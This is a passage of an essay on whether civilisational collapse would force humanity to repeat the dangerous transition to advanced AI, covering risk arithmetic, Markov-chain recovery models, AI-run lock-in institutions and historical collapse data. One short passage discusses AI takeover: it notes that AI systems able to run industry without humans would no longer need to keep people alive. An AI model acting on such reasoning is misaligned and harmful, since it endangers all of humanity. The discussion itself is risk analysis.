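The model also depends on what counts as a setback. MacAskill's threshold is 100 years of lost technology. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt thinks that losing even ten years could make humanity repeat much of the dangerous period, and that such setbacks are more likely than 100-year ones. For smaller losses, though, researchers would need to specify exactly what a society had lost, because "ten years" could mean very different things.

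OscarD replied that the threshold can also be too low. If people had built aligned superintelligence several centuries before a 100-year setback, they might still have it afterwards. OscarD would define a setback as a society with aligned superintelligence losing every aligned system.

This definition fits the question about alignment better. A regional breakdown could qualify if all the aligned systems ran in the affected regions, even if people elsewhere still had computers and universities. A severe disaster would not qualify if enough systems survived to help rebuild. A supply shock would probably not qualify at first, since existing chips would keep working, but it could if they wore out before replacements arrived.

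Counting shorter setbacks would raise q but probably lower p2, because many of the people, records and institutions that made the first success possible would survive. If q doubled from 10% to 20% and rerun risk halved from 17% to 8.5%, Sisyphus risk would stay at 1.4 points, so a lower threshold would not necessarily increase it.

Cotton-Barratt noticed a related problem with how MacAskill defined the end of the first run. MacAskill had set it at the point of lasting security, with stable aligned superintelligence and reasonably good global governance, but much of his argument concerns disasters soon after human-level AI. MacAskill agreed that this was a mistake. For the simple model, he moved the end of the first run to the moment when people have solved alignment even for superintelligence, which he expects to come before good governance. Cotton-Barratt asked why alignment should come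 first. The order affects q a lot, since a world that already had good governance would have fewer wars to set it back.

### Arepo's models of repeated recovery

Arepo had worked on a more detailed version of the same problem before MacAskill's post. In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, Arepo argues that people who study disasters pay too much attention to recovery, because regaining modern technology would only return humanity to the period in which it can destroy itself. The better question, in Arepo's view, is whether civilisation eventually spreads to other stars, which Arepo treats as the point of lasting security.

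The models are Markov chains. A Markov chain is a set of states, with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others. The basic version has these states:

- Extinction means that the form of life people care about has ended for good.
- Survival covers the years or decades after a severe catastrophe, when people struggle to stay alive.
- Preindustrial and industrial civilisations have technology from before and after the first industrial revolution, but cannot yet do themselves civilisation-wide damage.
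- A civilisation in the time of perils can.
- A multiplanetary civilisation has at least two settlements that could each continue alone.
- An interstellar civilisation has self-sustaining colonies around at least two stars, or has become secure in some other way.

A civilisation in the time of perils can move forward to the multiplanetary state, fall back to an earlier one or go extinct. In this "cyclical" model, a civilisation that falls back and recovers returns to the time of perils with the same chances as before. A later version, *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, counts a very well-maintained bunker system or a hollowed-out asteroid as a separate settlement if at least one kind of disaster on that scale could hit the other settlements without reaching it.

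Arepo says that the calculator built on these models fits MacAskill's concerns if readers replace "multiplanetary" with "post-AGI" in their heads, where AGI means AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board. A small case makes the connection plain. Let x be the chance of getting safely out of the time of perils on one attempt, and s the chance of falling back. If recovery is certain, the chance of eventual success is

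W = x / (1 − s).

With MacAskill's figures, x is 0.83 × 0.9, or 0.747, and s is 0.083. That makes W about 81.5%, leaving the same 18.5% chance of failure as before. MacAskill's formula for repeated setbacks is therefore a simple case of the cyclical model.

Arepo's "decay" model lets the chances change after each catastrophe. The first civilisation to recover might find some coal, but later ones might not, and Arepo thinks reserves of phosphorus, which farming needs, could run out around the second or third recovery. Later societies might be more careful with dangerous technology, but Arepo expects resources to get scarcer overall. As an illustration, suppose each attempt has four-fifths of the previous attempt's chance of getting out safely, while the chance of falling back stays the same. The chance of eventual success is then x / (1 − 0.8s). Decay matters more when collapses are more common.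 With q at 10%, it lowers the chance of eventual success only from 81.5% to 80.0%, but with q at 50%, the chance falls from about 71% to 62%.

If each collapse uses up resources needed for the next recovery, humanity has a limited number of attempts, and saving resources may matter more than speeding up any one recovery. A nuclear war that destroyed cities and materials could then be worse than a pandemic that left them intact. If later attempts were nearly as good as earlier ones but each had a low chance of success, small but lasting damage could add up over many attempts.

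The most detailed model tracks progress within the time of perils year by year, so it can also include setbacks far smaller than a collapse. Arepo supposes that the chance of a major catastrophe is 0.2% a year and that an economic depression sets progress back by ten years. The extra decade adds about two percentage points to the chance of one. If a catastrophe lowers the long-term chance of success by a fifth, the depression reduces expected long-term value by about 0.4%.

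*Two tools for rethinking existential risk* turns the models into calculators that show how a particular event would change the outcome, using estimates that users must supply themselves. Arepo acknowledges that the models treat the development of AI crudely and leave out changes in values. They also take little account of history, so they treat a society that lost industry last year much like one that took a thousand years to build it.

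Arepo also raises the problem that people's estimates should change as they see how attempts turn out, which Simon's coins make clearer. If humanity had collapsed and recovered a hundred times without dying out or reaching the stars, people should conclude that both outcomes are unlikely on any single attempt. Arepo did not include such lessons in the calculations in advance, because people have to choose what to do now with the information they have. But the lessons affect today's estimates too. In the example with 30% and 4%, allowing for what people would learn from one success changed Sisyphus risk before anyone had succeeded.

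### Nuclear war, patient giving and rival powers

The best-supported of MacAskill's practical conclusions is that nuclear war and engineered pandemics matter more than their direct chances of causing extinction suggest. A 10% chance of a pandemic-driven setback and a 10% rerun risk would add about one percentage point to Ord's 3.3% estimate for pandemics. One commenter doubted that the argument adds much weight to climate change, because advanced AI would almost certainly solve that problem, whereas rival states might keep their nuclear weapons. Another thought the argument should change people's views only slightly, since anyone who expected wars and pandemics to destabilise the world already had good reason to prevent them. Cotton-Barratt said the conclusions point in the right direction but are "maybe not a huge deal". That seems fair for alignment itself, where the extra risk is one or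 two percentage points, but less fair for nuclear war, where the total risk could be several times the direct risk.

MacAskill also thinks the argument gives donors more reason to save money for use after advanced AI arrives. If the first success ended the dangerous period for good, donors should spend nearly everything beforehand, but if setbacks remain possible, there will be useful work to do afterwards. Ord adds that the world is worth more to protect once it has made the transition. If the transition carries a 10% existential risk, the world before it has 90% of the expected value it would have afterwards. A disaster after the transition would therefore destroy about 11% more expected value than the same disaster before it. In reply to Oliver Sourbut, Ord confirmed that this comparison does not account for how easy the disaster would be to prevent.

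An 11% increase is a modest reason to wait. One commenter noted that aligned AI would probably create enormous wealth, so money saved today might be a tiny share of what people could later spend on preventing disasters. The savings would also have to survive any setback that destroyed the rest of that wealth. A donor who wants to help people recover would probably do better to pay for supplies, records and refuges in advance than to leave a large sum in a bank.

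The most disputed conclusion is that a world with fewer rival powers would be safer. If one widely trusted coalition controlled the leading AI and much of the world's military force, fewer actors could start a global war, so q should fall. MacAskill accepts that a cruel or incompetent dominant power would be terrifying, and he considers Sisyphus risk only a small point in favour of unity.

Simon doubts even the small point. Rulers sometimes treat their people better because they fear foreign enemies, so a world government might oppress its citizens more and face more unrest. He also thinks AI systems might have more reason to cooperate with people if they needed human partners to compete with other AI systems. Another commenter pointed out that an attempt to gain lasting control of the world could cause the war it was meant to prevent. Other nuclear powers might attack before one country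 secured its lead, even if that country's leaders had good intentions.

The arithmetic strongly supports that last reply. With p at 17%, lowering q from 10% to 5% reduces eventual existential risk by about 0.8 points. A bid for dominance that raised first-run risk by the same amount would cancel that benefit. An increase of that size is easy to imagine, since the struggle for control would take place during the first run.

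MacAskill suspects that a setback could affect the quality of a surviving civilisation at least as much as it affects existential risk, though he is unsure whether the change would be for better or worse. Present society is unusually liberal and democratic compared with past societies, so the one that eventually replaced it might well be less so. Catastrophes may also be more likely in a world with many independent powers than under a single authoritarian government, so a setback would more often destroy a relatively free society. But if people had already locked themselves into a bad system, a setback could eventually give their descendants a chance to choose a different one, though everyone who lived through it would suffer terribly.

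## The view that advanced AI would prevent or outlast a collapse

Sisyphus risk exists only if a disaster can cause people who have advanced AI to lose it. In two replies to MacAskill's post, Davidson doubted that this would happen easily.

Davidson's first reply concerns pandemics. Machines don't fall ill, and they need only mines and some source of energy. An engineered disease that killed most engineers and electricians would close many industries today, but it would do much less damage if robots did that work. He adds that a few AI systems could hold the practical know-how of nearly every trade. He suspects that a pandemic could cause a catastrophic setback only if it struck before human-level robotics arrived. The argument is weaker for nuclear war, which would destroy power stations and data centres along with the people who run them.

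Davidson's second reply is that survivors would try hard to keep the best models and, he thinks, would very likely succeed. For the first couple of decades, they could run the models on hardware that still worked and ask them what to do next. They might first store the weights on hard drives instead of solid-state drives, then move them to something that lasts longer. Later they could work out the minimum chip-making and repair needed to keep a few systems running indefinitely. He calls this a hunch. It depends on enough chips and power surviving the first years, and on some of the survivors having access to the weights.

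Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at Forethought, thinks even a much later society would spend a lot of money recovering what its predecessors knew. Investors and scientists gain a huge advantage from knowing early which technologies will work, so people would have good reason to decipher old hard drives. Palladium's *Will Future Civilizations Bother to Excavate Our Remains?* argues that all civilisations read the texts they inherit, but that the systematic study of old objects and sites is rare and may even be unique to ours, which casts doubt on this. The profit motive might be enough without any interest in history, but people would still need to know that a dead drive was worth deciphering.

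### Institutions that could last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. The goal could be almost anything, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons or keeping decisions democratic. They mostly leave aside how likely this is to happen.

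AI might remove the causes that brought down past states, such as foreign invasions, new leaders who wanted something different from their predecessors, and soldiers who joined rebellions. The Aztec Empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew it. An institution staffed by AI would have officials who never aged, and if its developers had solved alignment, those officials would not want to rebel. A single dominant power would also have no foreign enemies.

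The institution would first have to preserve its goals without errors. The simplest method is to store several copies of the data and trust the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors in different copies are unrelated. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³,

or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by doing each step on several machines and passing on the commonest answer. As Finnveden and colleagues explain, the extra hardware this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even enormous calculations stay affordable.

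These methods assume that the data are digital and that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer damages every copy inside it, so the institution would also have to keep copies in many places and replace any it lost.

That last requirement matters most in a collapse. If ten sites each have an independent 10% chance of losing their copy in any decade, and someone replaces the lost copies every decade, the chance of losing all ten at once within two centuries is about 2 in a billion. If nobody replaces them, the chance that none is left after two centuries is about 27%. Both figures are far too optimistic if a single disaster could hit every site. Copying therefore protects an institution very well against local accidents, as long as someone or something can still make new copies.

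Even with accurate storage, AI systems' goals might shift, because the systems have to keep learning about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often to a well-tested state, having other copies supervise them, and taking majority votes to cancel random changes. For a hard decision, the institution could start a fresh copy that had no chance to drift. They are less certain of the argument about preventing drift than of the one about storage.

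The argument also covers natural disasters. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten people worldwide mainly because dust can block the sun for years and kill crops. An AI civilisation could get through those years on nuclear power or stored energy. Its human subjects would still need food, so the institution might survive a disaster that starved most of the people it was meant to serve.

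The argument assumes an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically, and has as many loyal AI workers as it needs to run its power stations, factories and army. The alignment problem would be somewhat easier then, because human-level systems would be enough and no competitor could force the institution to hurry. But Finnveden and colleagues do not say that such stability would be possible as soon as AGI was developed. MacAskill expects the first few decades after AGI to be messy, with several powers controlling advanced systems and shaky cooperation between them. Space colonies would not help quickly either. MacAskill estimates that civilisation could double its energy use about forty times before it had to leave the solar system, and those doublings could take decades even with explosive growth.

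Extreme stability would also preserve mistakes. If nobody could remove an institution with bad values, that would itself be an existential catastrophe. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to make society stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting and moral reflection. Such a society could survive a collapse and still correct itself, though its founders would have to choose those sources well.

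### Whether a collapse could come first

If AI is advancing fast enough, there is little time for a collapse to happen before advanced AI arrives. The strength of this argument depends on which AI milestone people have in mind.

In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The milestone measures the automation of one kind of office work, so a company could reach it and still need people for physical work such as replacing a burnt-out electrical transformer.

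Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, makes a forecast much closer to what this view requires. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using robots, factories and power stations already in place. In January 2026, she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

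Cotra debated the forecast with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, and *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* shows that they are very far apart. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

The table shows the chance of a collapse before each of these dates. The yearly rates are illustrative. Arepo used 0.2% as an example rate for major catastrophes, and 1% is five times that.

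| Milestone | Years from the end of 2026 | At 0.2% a year | At 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, mid 2028 (AI Futures Project) | 1.5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Self-sufficient AI, early 2036 (Cotra) | 9 | 1.8% | 8.6% |
| Self-sufficient AI, median date (Lee) | 50 | 9.5% | 39.5% |

If Cotra's date is right, a collapse would probably come too late to matter, but if Lee's is right, the risk is between about 10% and 40%. The coding forecast is the wrong row to use when judging whether to worry about collapse.

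Expectations about speed differ even more widely. Cotra told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that there is a pretty good chance the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers. She thinks most economists expect a slightly larger population with somewhat better technology by then.

### War on the way to advanced AI

The table is based on a yearly risk that stays the same as AI advances, but Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks the risk will probably rise. He argues that an AI takeoff, a period in which AI automates research and technology changes very quickly, could make nuclear war more likely.

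He starts from the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states fight when both would do better to settle. One reason is that they cannot make promises that bind them later. Today, a nuclear power that breaks the peace can expect retaliation. A state that got far enough ahead in AI might be able to disarm its rivals and escape retaliation, so they would have little reason to trust its promise not to. A rival that saw this coming might fight while it still could, even if both states were rational and well informed.

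States may also go to war because they have secret information about their own strength. Fast research would give them more secrets, and a government might hesitate to reveal a new weapon in case its enemies found a defence. Leaders could also misjudge the situation, since they would have little time to understand each new technology and no similar episode to learn from. Cotton-Barratt worries that frightened people might fall back on national pride, which makes compromise harder.

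He notes that, with no other information, one might think a takeoff equally likely to multiply the risk of nuclear war by ten or divide it by ten. Even that would be alarming. Suppose the same were true of collapse as a whole. At 0.2% a year, the chance of a collapse in the nine years before Cotra's date is 1.8%. At 2% a year it would be 16.6%, and at 0.02% about 0.2%. The average of the last two is 8.4%, more than four times the original figure. If the risk did rise tenfold, a collapse would be more likely in those nine years than in fifty years at the original rate.

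AI could also help keep the peace. Cotton-Barratt suggests developing trusted tools that help states understand the situation and reach agreements. He also suggests that states commit early to sharing power, so that nobody feels driven to attack. Finnveden and colleagues raise the possibility that rivals could make a compromise binding by jointly designing AI systems to embody it and giving those systems the military power to enforce it. But governments would have to trust such systems with their survival, and Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to rise before anyone has tools that are good enough and trusted enough. Like Tomasik, he expects war to make states hurry, so he doubts it would buy time for caution. He adds that the survivors would probably keep most of their technology.

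### When people no longer know how

If a few AI systems hold the know-how of every trade, fewer people will have a reason to learn it, which becomes a problem if the systems stop running. After a long blackout, for example, an electricity company might need experienced staff to restart the grid because the AI it relied on for this would have no power.

Lee describes a similar problem in chip-making. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who look after particular machines. Much the same could happen if AI systems had replaced those people and then stopped working.

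Cotra has two answers to the problem of tacit knowledge. Companies will train AI on the work of chip-factory staff because automating it is profitable, and future systems may learn well enough to work out the rest by trial and error. Both answers help if some capable AI survives. That AI could also teach people, which is roughly what Davidson expects in the first decades after a disaster. An open-weight model on a private machine might do some of this work, but would probably be weaker than the systems that had run the factory.

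The most fragile time may come just before full automation. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. She also expects a period when many robots are at work, a few people still do odd jobs, and nobody can be sure whether those people are replaceable. If a collapse came then, the former staff could be long gone and the machines unable to keep working without people. Companies could reduce this danger by paying people to practise work that AI normally does, but this would look wasteful in any year without a disaster.

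### Robots that can repair robots

To survive without people, machines would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build the data centres and power stations to run them. They would also have to repair everything that broke, including each other. Cotra says AI clearly could not do this at the start of 2026.

In the debate with Lee, she estimated that manufacturers were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but agreed with him that these were not very useful yet. She suspects that the main obstacle is their "brains", which companies are improving by training robots on physical tasks. If she is right, better AI could make existing robot bodies useful fairly quickly.

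Lee thinks robot bodies are also a serious problem. Human hands have many touch sensors and can hold something firmly without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He points to Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. When he saw them working six years earlier, he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

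Production could grow quickly once the robots were good enough. If factories made 10,000 a year and doubled their output annually, they would reach 100 million a year after a little over thirteen years and a billion after about seventeen. This fits Lee's guess that getting from a working prototype to a fleet of that size would take ten to twenty years. But a robot that wore out in a week would have to be replaced 52 times a year, and every replacement would need motors, chips and batteries from supply chains that the collapse had interrupted.

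Cotra mentions a stranger route, in which superintelligent systems design tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, that need no ordinary factories. She does not think anyone can assign this a very low probability. Lee accepts that a sufficiently clever AI might find something like this, but thinks it could take decades to develop.

Most collapses would leave survivors, so AI would not have to be fully self-sufficient. Unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces could do physical jobs under an AI's direction. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could replace people completely. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands of people would be enough alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone in Chile. In MacAskill's extreme case, a catastrophe leaves 8 million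 people alive. That would be more than enough by Cotra's estimate but too few by Lee's, even if every survivor lived near a mine or factory and agreed to work under an AI's direction.

Advanced AI could outlast a deep collapse only if companies had already automated mining, manufacturing and repair, and kept working copies of the whole production chain in places the same disaster would not reach. AI capable of this work would help little if people were still doing most of it when the disaster came. Surviving a supply shock would take much less preparation, because people could keep existing systems running while they rebuilt the factories.

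Alignment would also have to come before self-sufficiency. Cotra uses this milestone to think about AI takeover, because AI systems that still needed human workers would destroy themselves by killing everyone. If robots could keep the power on after a plague, AI systems would no longer have that reason to keep people alive.

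## What past collapses show about depth and recovery

The arithmetic so far relies on guesses for u, the chance that a collapsed civilisation never recovers, and for how often a disaster does lasting damage. About five thousand years of failed states offer some evidence on both, and on what survivors keep, which affects how well prepared anyone would be for a second attempt at advanced AI.

### Why societies become fragile

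In Tainter's theory, when harvests fail or neighbours attack, a state adds canals, officials, soldiers or laws, and then has to keep paying for them. It tends to use the cheapest and most effective solutions first, so later ones bring smaller returns.

The invented figures in the table show why this is dangerous. Each layer of officials in a farming state consumes 10 units of grain a year. The first layer organises canals and adds 50 units to the harvest, and the next three add 20, 12 and 11. In a bad year, drought halves everything the officials add.

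| Layers of officials | Grain added | Cost | Left over in a normal year | Left over in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 15 |
| 3 | 82 | 30 | 52 | 11 |
| 4 | 93 | 40 | 53 | 6.5 |

In a normal year, each layer produces more than it uses, so adding one is not an obvious mistake. But after a drought, the state with four layers has less than half as much left over as the state with two. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, value Tainter's idea because it fits many different cases. They add that the data are often scarce and that interpretations depend heavily on each author's judgement.

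The complexity scientist Peter Turchin's structural-demographic theory, which builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, explains crises through relations between ordinary people, elites and the state. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory as a cycle with five stages. A young state grows, and most people live fairly well. Then the population outgrows the economy, wages fall, and the rich profit from cheap labour. Before long there are more rich and ambitious people than powerful positions, and they compete for those positions. Elites also protect their low taxes, so the state runs short of money and loses the public's trust. By the last stage, a riot, famine or assassination can set off a general crisis.

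Researchers combine measures of poverty, elite rivalry and state finances into a Political Stress Indicator. A high score means serious trouble is likely, but the theory does not predict what form it will take or how bad it will be.

Luke Kemp, a collapse researcher affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sees domination as central to collapse. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he argues that once people depended on food that could be stored and stolen, such as grain, small groups with better weapons could seize it and rule. Kemp calls the resulting collection of hierarchies a "Goliath". Wealth and power become increasingly concentrated, which weakens the society until an outside shock brings it down. Stephen Harold Riggins, who reviewed the book for Peace Magazine (2026), thinks Kemp surely exaggerates the harm done by inequality.

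Roman raises a difficulty for both Turchin and Kemp. Elites mismanage things and classes quarrel throughout a society's history, so neither explains why the society collapsed when it did. Scarce resources don't explain the timing either, because societies usually respond to scarcity by becoming more complex.

It helps to treat these theories as accounts of what makes a society more or less resilient. On this reading, a society collapses when a shock is too big for the resilience it has left, so a weak state may last for centuries through luck, and a large enough disaster may bring down even a strong one. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) gives the example of the Black Death, which led to a wider sharing of wealth and better rights for workers in England, while Egypt's rulers mostly responded with repression. Similarly, the same chip shortage might only disrupt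 supply in a well-run country but help start a regional breakdown in one already close to civil war.

### How often crises end in collapse

*All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of 168 crises, from prehistoric to industrial societies, because most theories of collapse rest on a few famous cases, such as Rome. The database records what happened in each crisis, including wars, epidemics and reforms. The study found no typical crisis, and the outcomes were largely unpredictable.

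According to FJehn's summary of the 2024 preprint of this work, about half the crises led to some kind of civil war, but only around 5% led to some kind of collapse. The median crisis lasted 22 years, though some lasted more than two centuries.

The 5% figure is less certain than it seems because it rests on only about eight of 168 cases. Even if the researchers had picked their crises at random, so few cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 9%. They also began with 250 cases and dropped 82 for lack of data. Some of those may have been societies that fell so far that they left few records. If a fifth of the 82 ended in collapse, the share among all 250 would be about 10%. Collapse still looks like an unusual end to a crisis.

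In the historical data, worse crises did not lead to more reform, and most led to none. Reform followed 65% of crises that included a revolution and 23% of those that did not. The reforms were things like wider voting rights and public services, so the data are only loose evidence about how people would regulate a dangerous technology. Still, they give little support to MacAskill's suggestion that a catastrophe might make survivors more cautious.

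The database's evidence on the theories is also mixed. Crises tend to be slightly more severe in the second half of a state's life, which fits Tainter's theory, though the trend is weak. FJehn thinks the data count against Turchin's cycles, because states do not reliably end in a major crisis. Hoyer and colleagues, who include Turchin, now compare crises to a ginkgo leaf, because the pressures beforehand are similar, like the narrow stem, but the outcomes spread out widely. Early republican Rome, nineteenth-century England and Russia, and the United States in the Progressive Era showed signs of serious crisis but avoided the worst through reform. According to the Complexity Science Hub, being able to send part of their populations abroad helped Rome and England.

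*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) records how long more than 440 states lasted, from 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp's book puts the average lifespan at 326 years, and at 155 for empires of more than a million square kilometres. An end date may mark anything from a full collapse to a coup or Rome's change from republic to empire, although the publisher describes the entries as "societal lifespans". Kemp left out 30 societies because experts disagreed about their dates or whether they were states. These include the Maya and the Indus Valley civilisation, whose collapses are among the best known.

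For these reasons, the dataset can't be used to calculate a collapse rate, and Kemp says it would be far more useful if it separated real collapses from changes of ruler. The dataset is better suited to testing whether states weaken with age. An earlier study of 42 empires found that age made no difference, with a state as likely to end in its first year as in its hundredth. Kemp and his colleagues studied 324 states from before 1800 and concluded that the risk rises as states get older. They explain the method in an article reprinted as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* in the Bangladesh Post.

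### The fall of the western Roman Empire

At its height, the Roman Empire ruled 60 to 70 million people. In less than a century, its western half went from being ruled by one emperor to being split among competing kingdoms. The population of the city of Rome eventually fell from about a million to 30,000.

Kemp imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in 360 CE. As a child, she might have lived in a busy market town, spoken Latin, used coins and seen Roman soldiers. By the age of sixty, she would have been living in a country with no large towns, currency or Roman officials, where the bathhouses stood empty. A landowner in southern France might have noticed little over the same years except a change in who collected the taxes. The eastern half of the empire, ruled from Constantinople, lasted another thousand years.

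Around 90% of Romans were farmers, and farming continued after the Western Roman Empire fell. So did Latin and many Roman customs, often under Germanic rulers who adopted them. Most of what was lost had depended on distant suppliers, a large market or someone to fund it. Collapsing societies typically lose long-distance trade, government services and some technologies, and some have stopped writing. Early states used writing largely for taxes and administration, so scribes could lose their only employer when the administration disappeared.

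Frontier AI is much more like the bathhouses than the farms, so it would probably be among the first things lost. But Rome's fall was very uneven, and a regional breakdown today could be too. One country might lose its data centres and most of its researchers while another kept training models under new owners.

Some places never recover from a collapse. Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi, had 10,000 to 15,000 people about a thousand years ago, then lost half of them within fifty years. Seshat's *Crisis consequences* database records both decline and collapse there between 1200 and 1250. People later abandoned the whole surrounding region, and Native Americans in the area have no stories about the city. Even so, much of its culture survived for centuries in other communities. *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (2026) notes that most past societies went through a fundamental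 change of government, often a violent one, without dying out.

The evidence about past collapses comes disproportionately from palaces and rich people's tombs. When families move from a city to the countryside, they leave so few traces that archaeologists may not be able to tell whether they moved or died. Written accounts can mislead too. The tomb inscription of Ankhtifi, a provincial governor in Egypt after the Old Kingdom fell, describes people so hungry that they ate their children. But archaeologists have found little sign of mass starvation, and ordinary people's tombs became richer in this period.

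Kemp argues that collapse has often benefited people who lived under oppressive rulers, though he stresses that it can also bring violence, displacement and death on a large scale. Ten years after Somalia's government fell in 1991, infant mortality was 24% lower and deaths in childbirth were 30% lower. But school enrolment and adult literacy had fallen, mainly because Western donors stopped funding education. People's health might therefore improve after a state fails even as the schooling that any later AI industry would need gets worse.

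### Whether the survivors would die out

In research for the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez asks whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She considers disasters that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, the last two with damaged infrastructure and a colder climate. Even the worst would leave 800,000 survivors, and she thinks extinction is fairly unlikely.

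Her first reason is what she calls the grace period. Survivors could live on stored food and other supplies for between a year and a decade while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. The learning would be hard. More than a hundred men on the Franklin Expedition slowly died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food.

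Her second reason is that survivors would live in scattered groups, so a drought or disease that destroyed one group would probably miss many others. Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is

0.99^800,

or about 1 in 3,000. With only 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%, but she doubts that groups so large would face such terrible odds.

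The argument depends heavily on each group's survival being independent of the others'. A long winter over the whole northern hemisphere could starve hundreds of groups at once, and Rodriguez accepts that such shared threats would raise the risk. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the death toll reaches somewhere between 99.999% and 99.9999%, which would leave between 80,000 and 8,000 people. This is a judgement, since no disaster on anything like that scale has happened in recorded history. Still, the argument gives good reason to think that most collapses would leave someone to rebuild.

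### How long industry would take to return

In a second post, Rodriguez asks whether the survivors' descendants would ever regain modern technology. She calls the post a rough draft from 2019 and 2020 and warns that parts are likely to be substantially wrong. She says she now thinks permanent stagnation is more likely than she did then, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for a very long time.

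She starts with a world reduced to hunting and gathering. Farming arose independently in several places after the last ice age, so she expects it to return quickly if the climate allows. Whether industry would return is harder to judge because it has begun only once. Song dynasty China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century when the dynasty fell. Some historians think China or Rome could have industrialised with better luck, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and institutions that rewarded invention.

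Her best guess is that industry would arrive about 10,000 years after farming if history ran again. Her pessimistic guess is 90,000 years, because there she assumes that only one rerun in ten would industrialise as early as we did. She then estimates how much faster or slower progress would be for people living among the remains of an earlier civilisation.

| What would be different | Effect on the speed of recovery |
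|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover goods and machines | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books and old objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times faster. That shortens the best guess to between 100 and 3,700 years, and the pessimistic estimate to between 1,000 and 33,000 years.

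The multiplier for institutions is the largest and one of the least certain. Rodriguez reasons that institutions can outlast technology, since modern governments still resemble Roman ones in some ways, but she calls the estimate very speculative. Roman law and political ideas inspired later states, but Britain lost its Roman administration within one lifetime. Without this multiplier, the others range from about 0.5 to 9, and the best guess becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. At the slow end, recovery would take longer than the first industrialisation did. If Tomasik is right that technology returns more reliably than democracy, the institutions that came back might also be the ones least suited to careful AI development.

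Rodriguez disputes the common objection that survivors would have too little fuel left to recover. One surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could reach such coal without advanced equipment, and could also use charcoal, wind and water power. Sulphur would be harder to get because people have already dug up most of the easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors would have to extract it from pyrite, which takes a good knowledge of chemistry.

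These replies work best for a collapse that happens soon, because every year of mining leaves less coal near the surface. Rodriguez doubts that the resources would last through many collapses, but she is less worried than Arepo about phosphorus and expects enough for at least several centuries of farming.

A commenter on her post called it too gloomy and expected survivors of most collapses to be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years. That might be possible where power stations and engineers survive, but it is much less likely for the descendants of hunter-gatherers. Her long estimates apply to the very worst collapses, and a society that kept its farms, workshops and libraries would start much further ahead.

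Rodriguez puts the chance of eventual recovery at 97% to 99.99%. She bases this on the chance that nature wipes out humanity first, using a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000. At that rate, the risk over 10,000 years is only about 1%. Her pessimistic case uses a much more cautious limit of 1 in 14,000 and gives a 32% to 93% chance of recovery. Both estimates assume that industry will return if people survive long enough, so they leave out the possibility that people survive but can never rebuild.

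Her main estimate fits MacAskill's figure of well over 95%, but the two are not independent because he advised her on the wider project. Taken at face value, her estimate puts u between 0.01% and 3%. If first-run risk is 17% and u is 3%, a collapse before advanced AI would lower existential risk only if rerun risk were below about 14.4%. Permanent failure to recover is then a fairly small part of the problem, and most of the argument is about who builds AI the second time.

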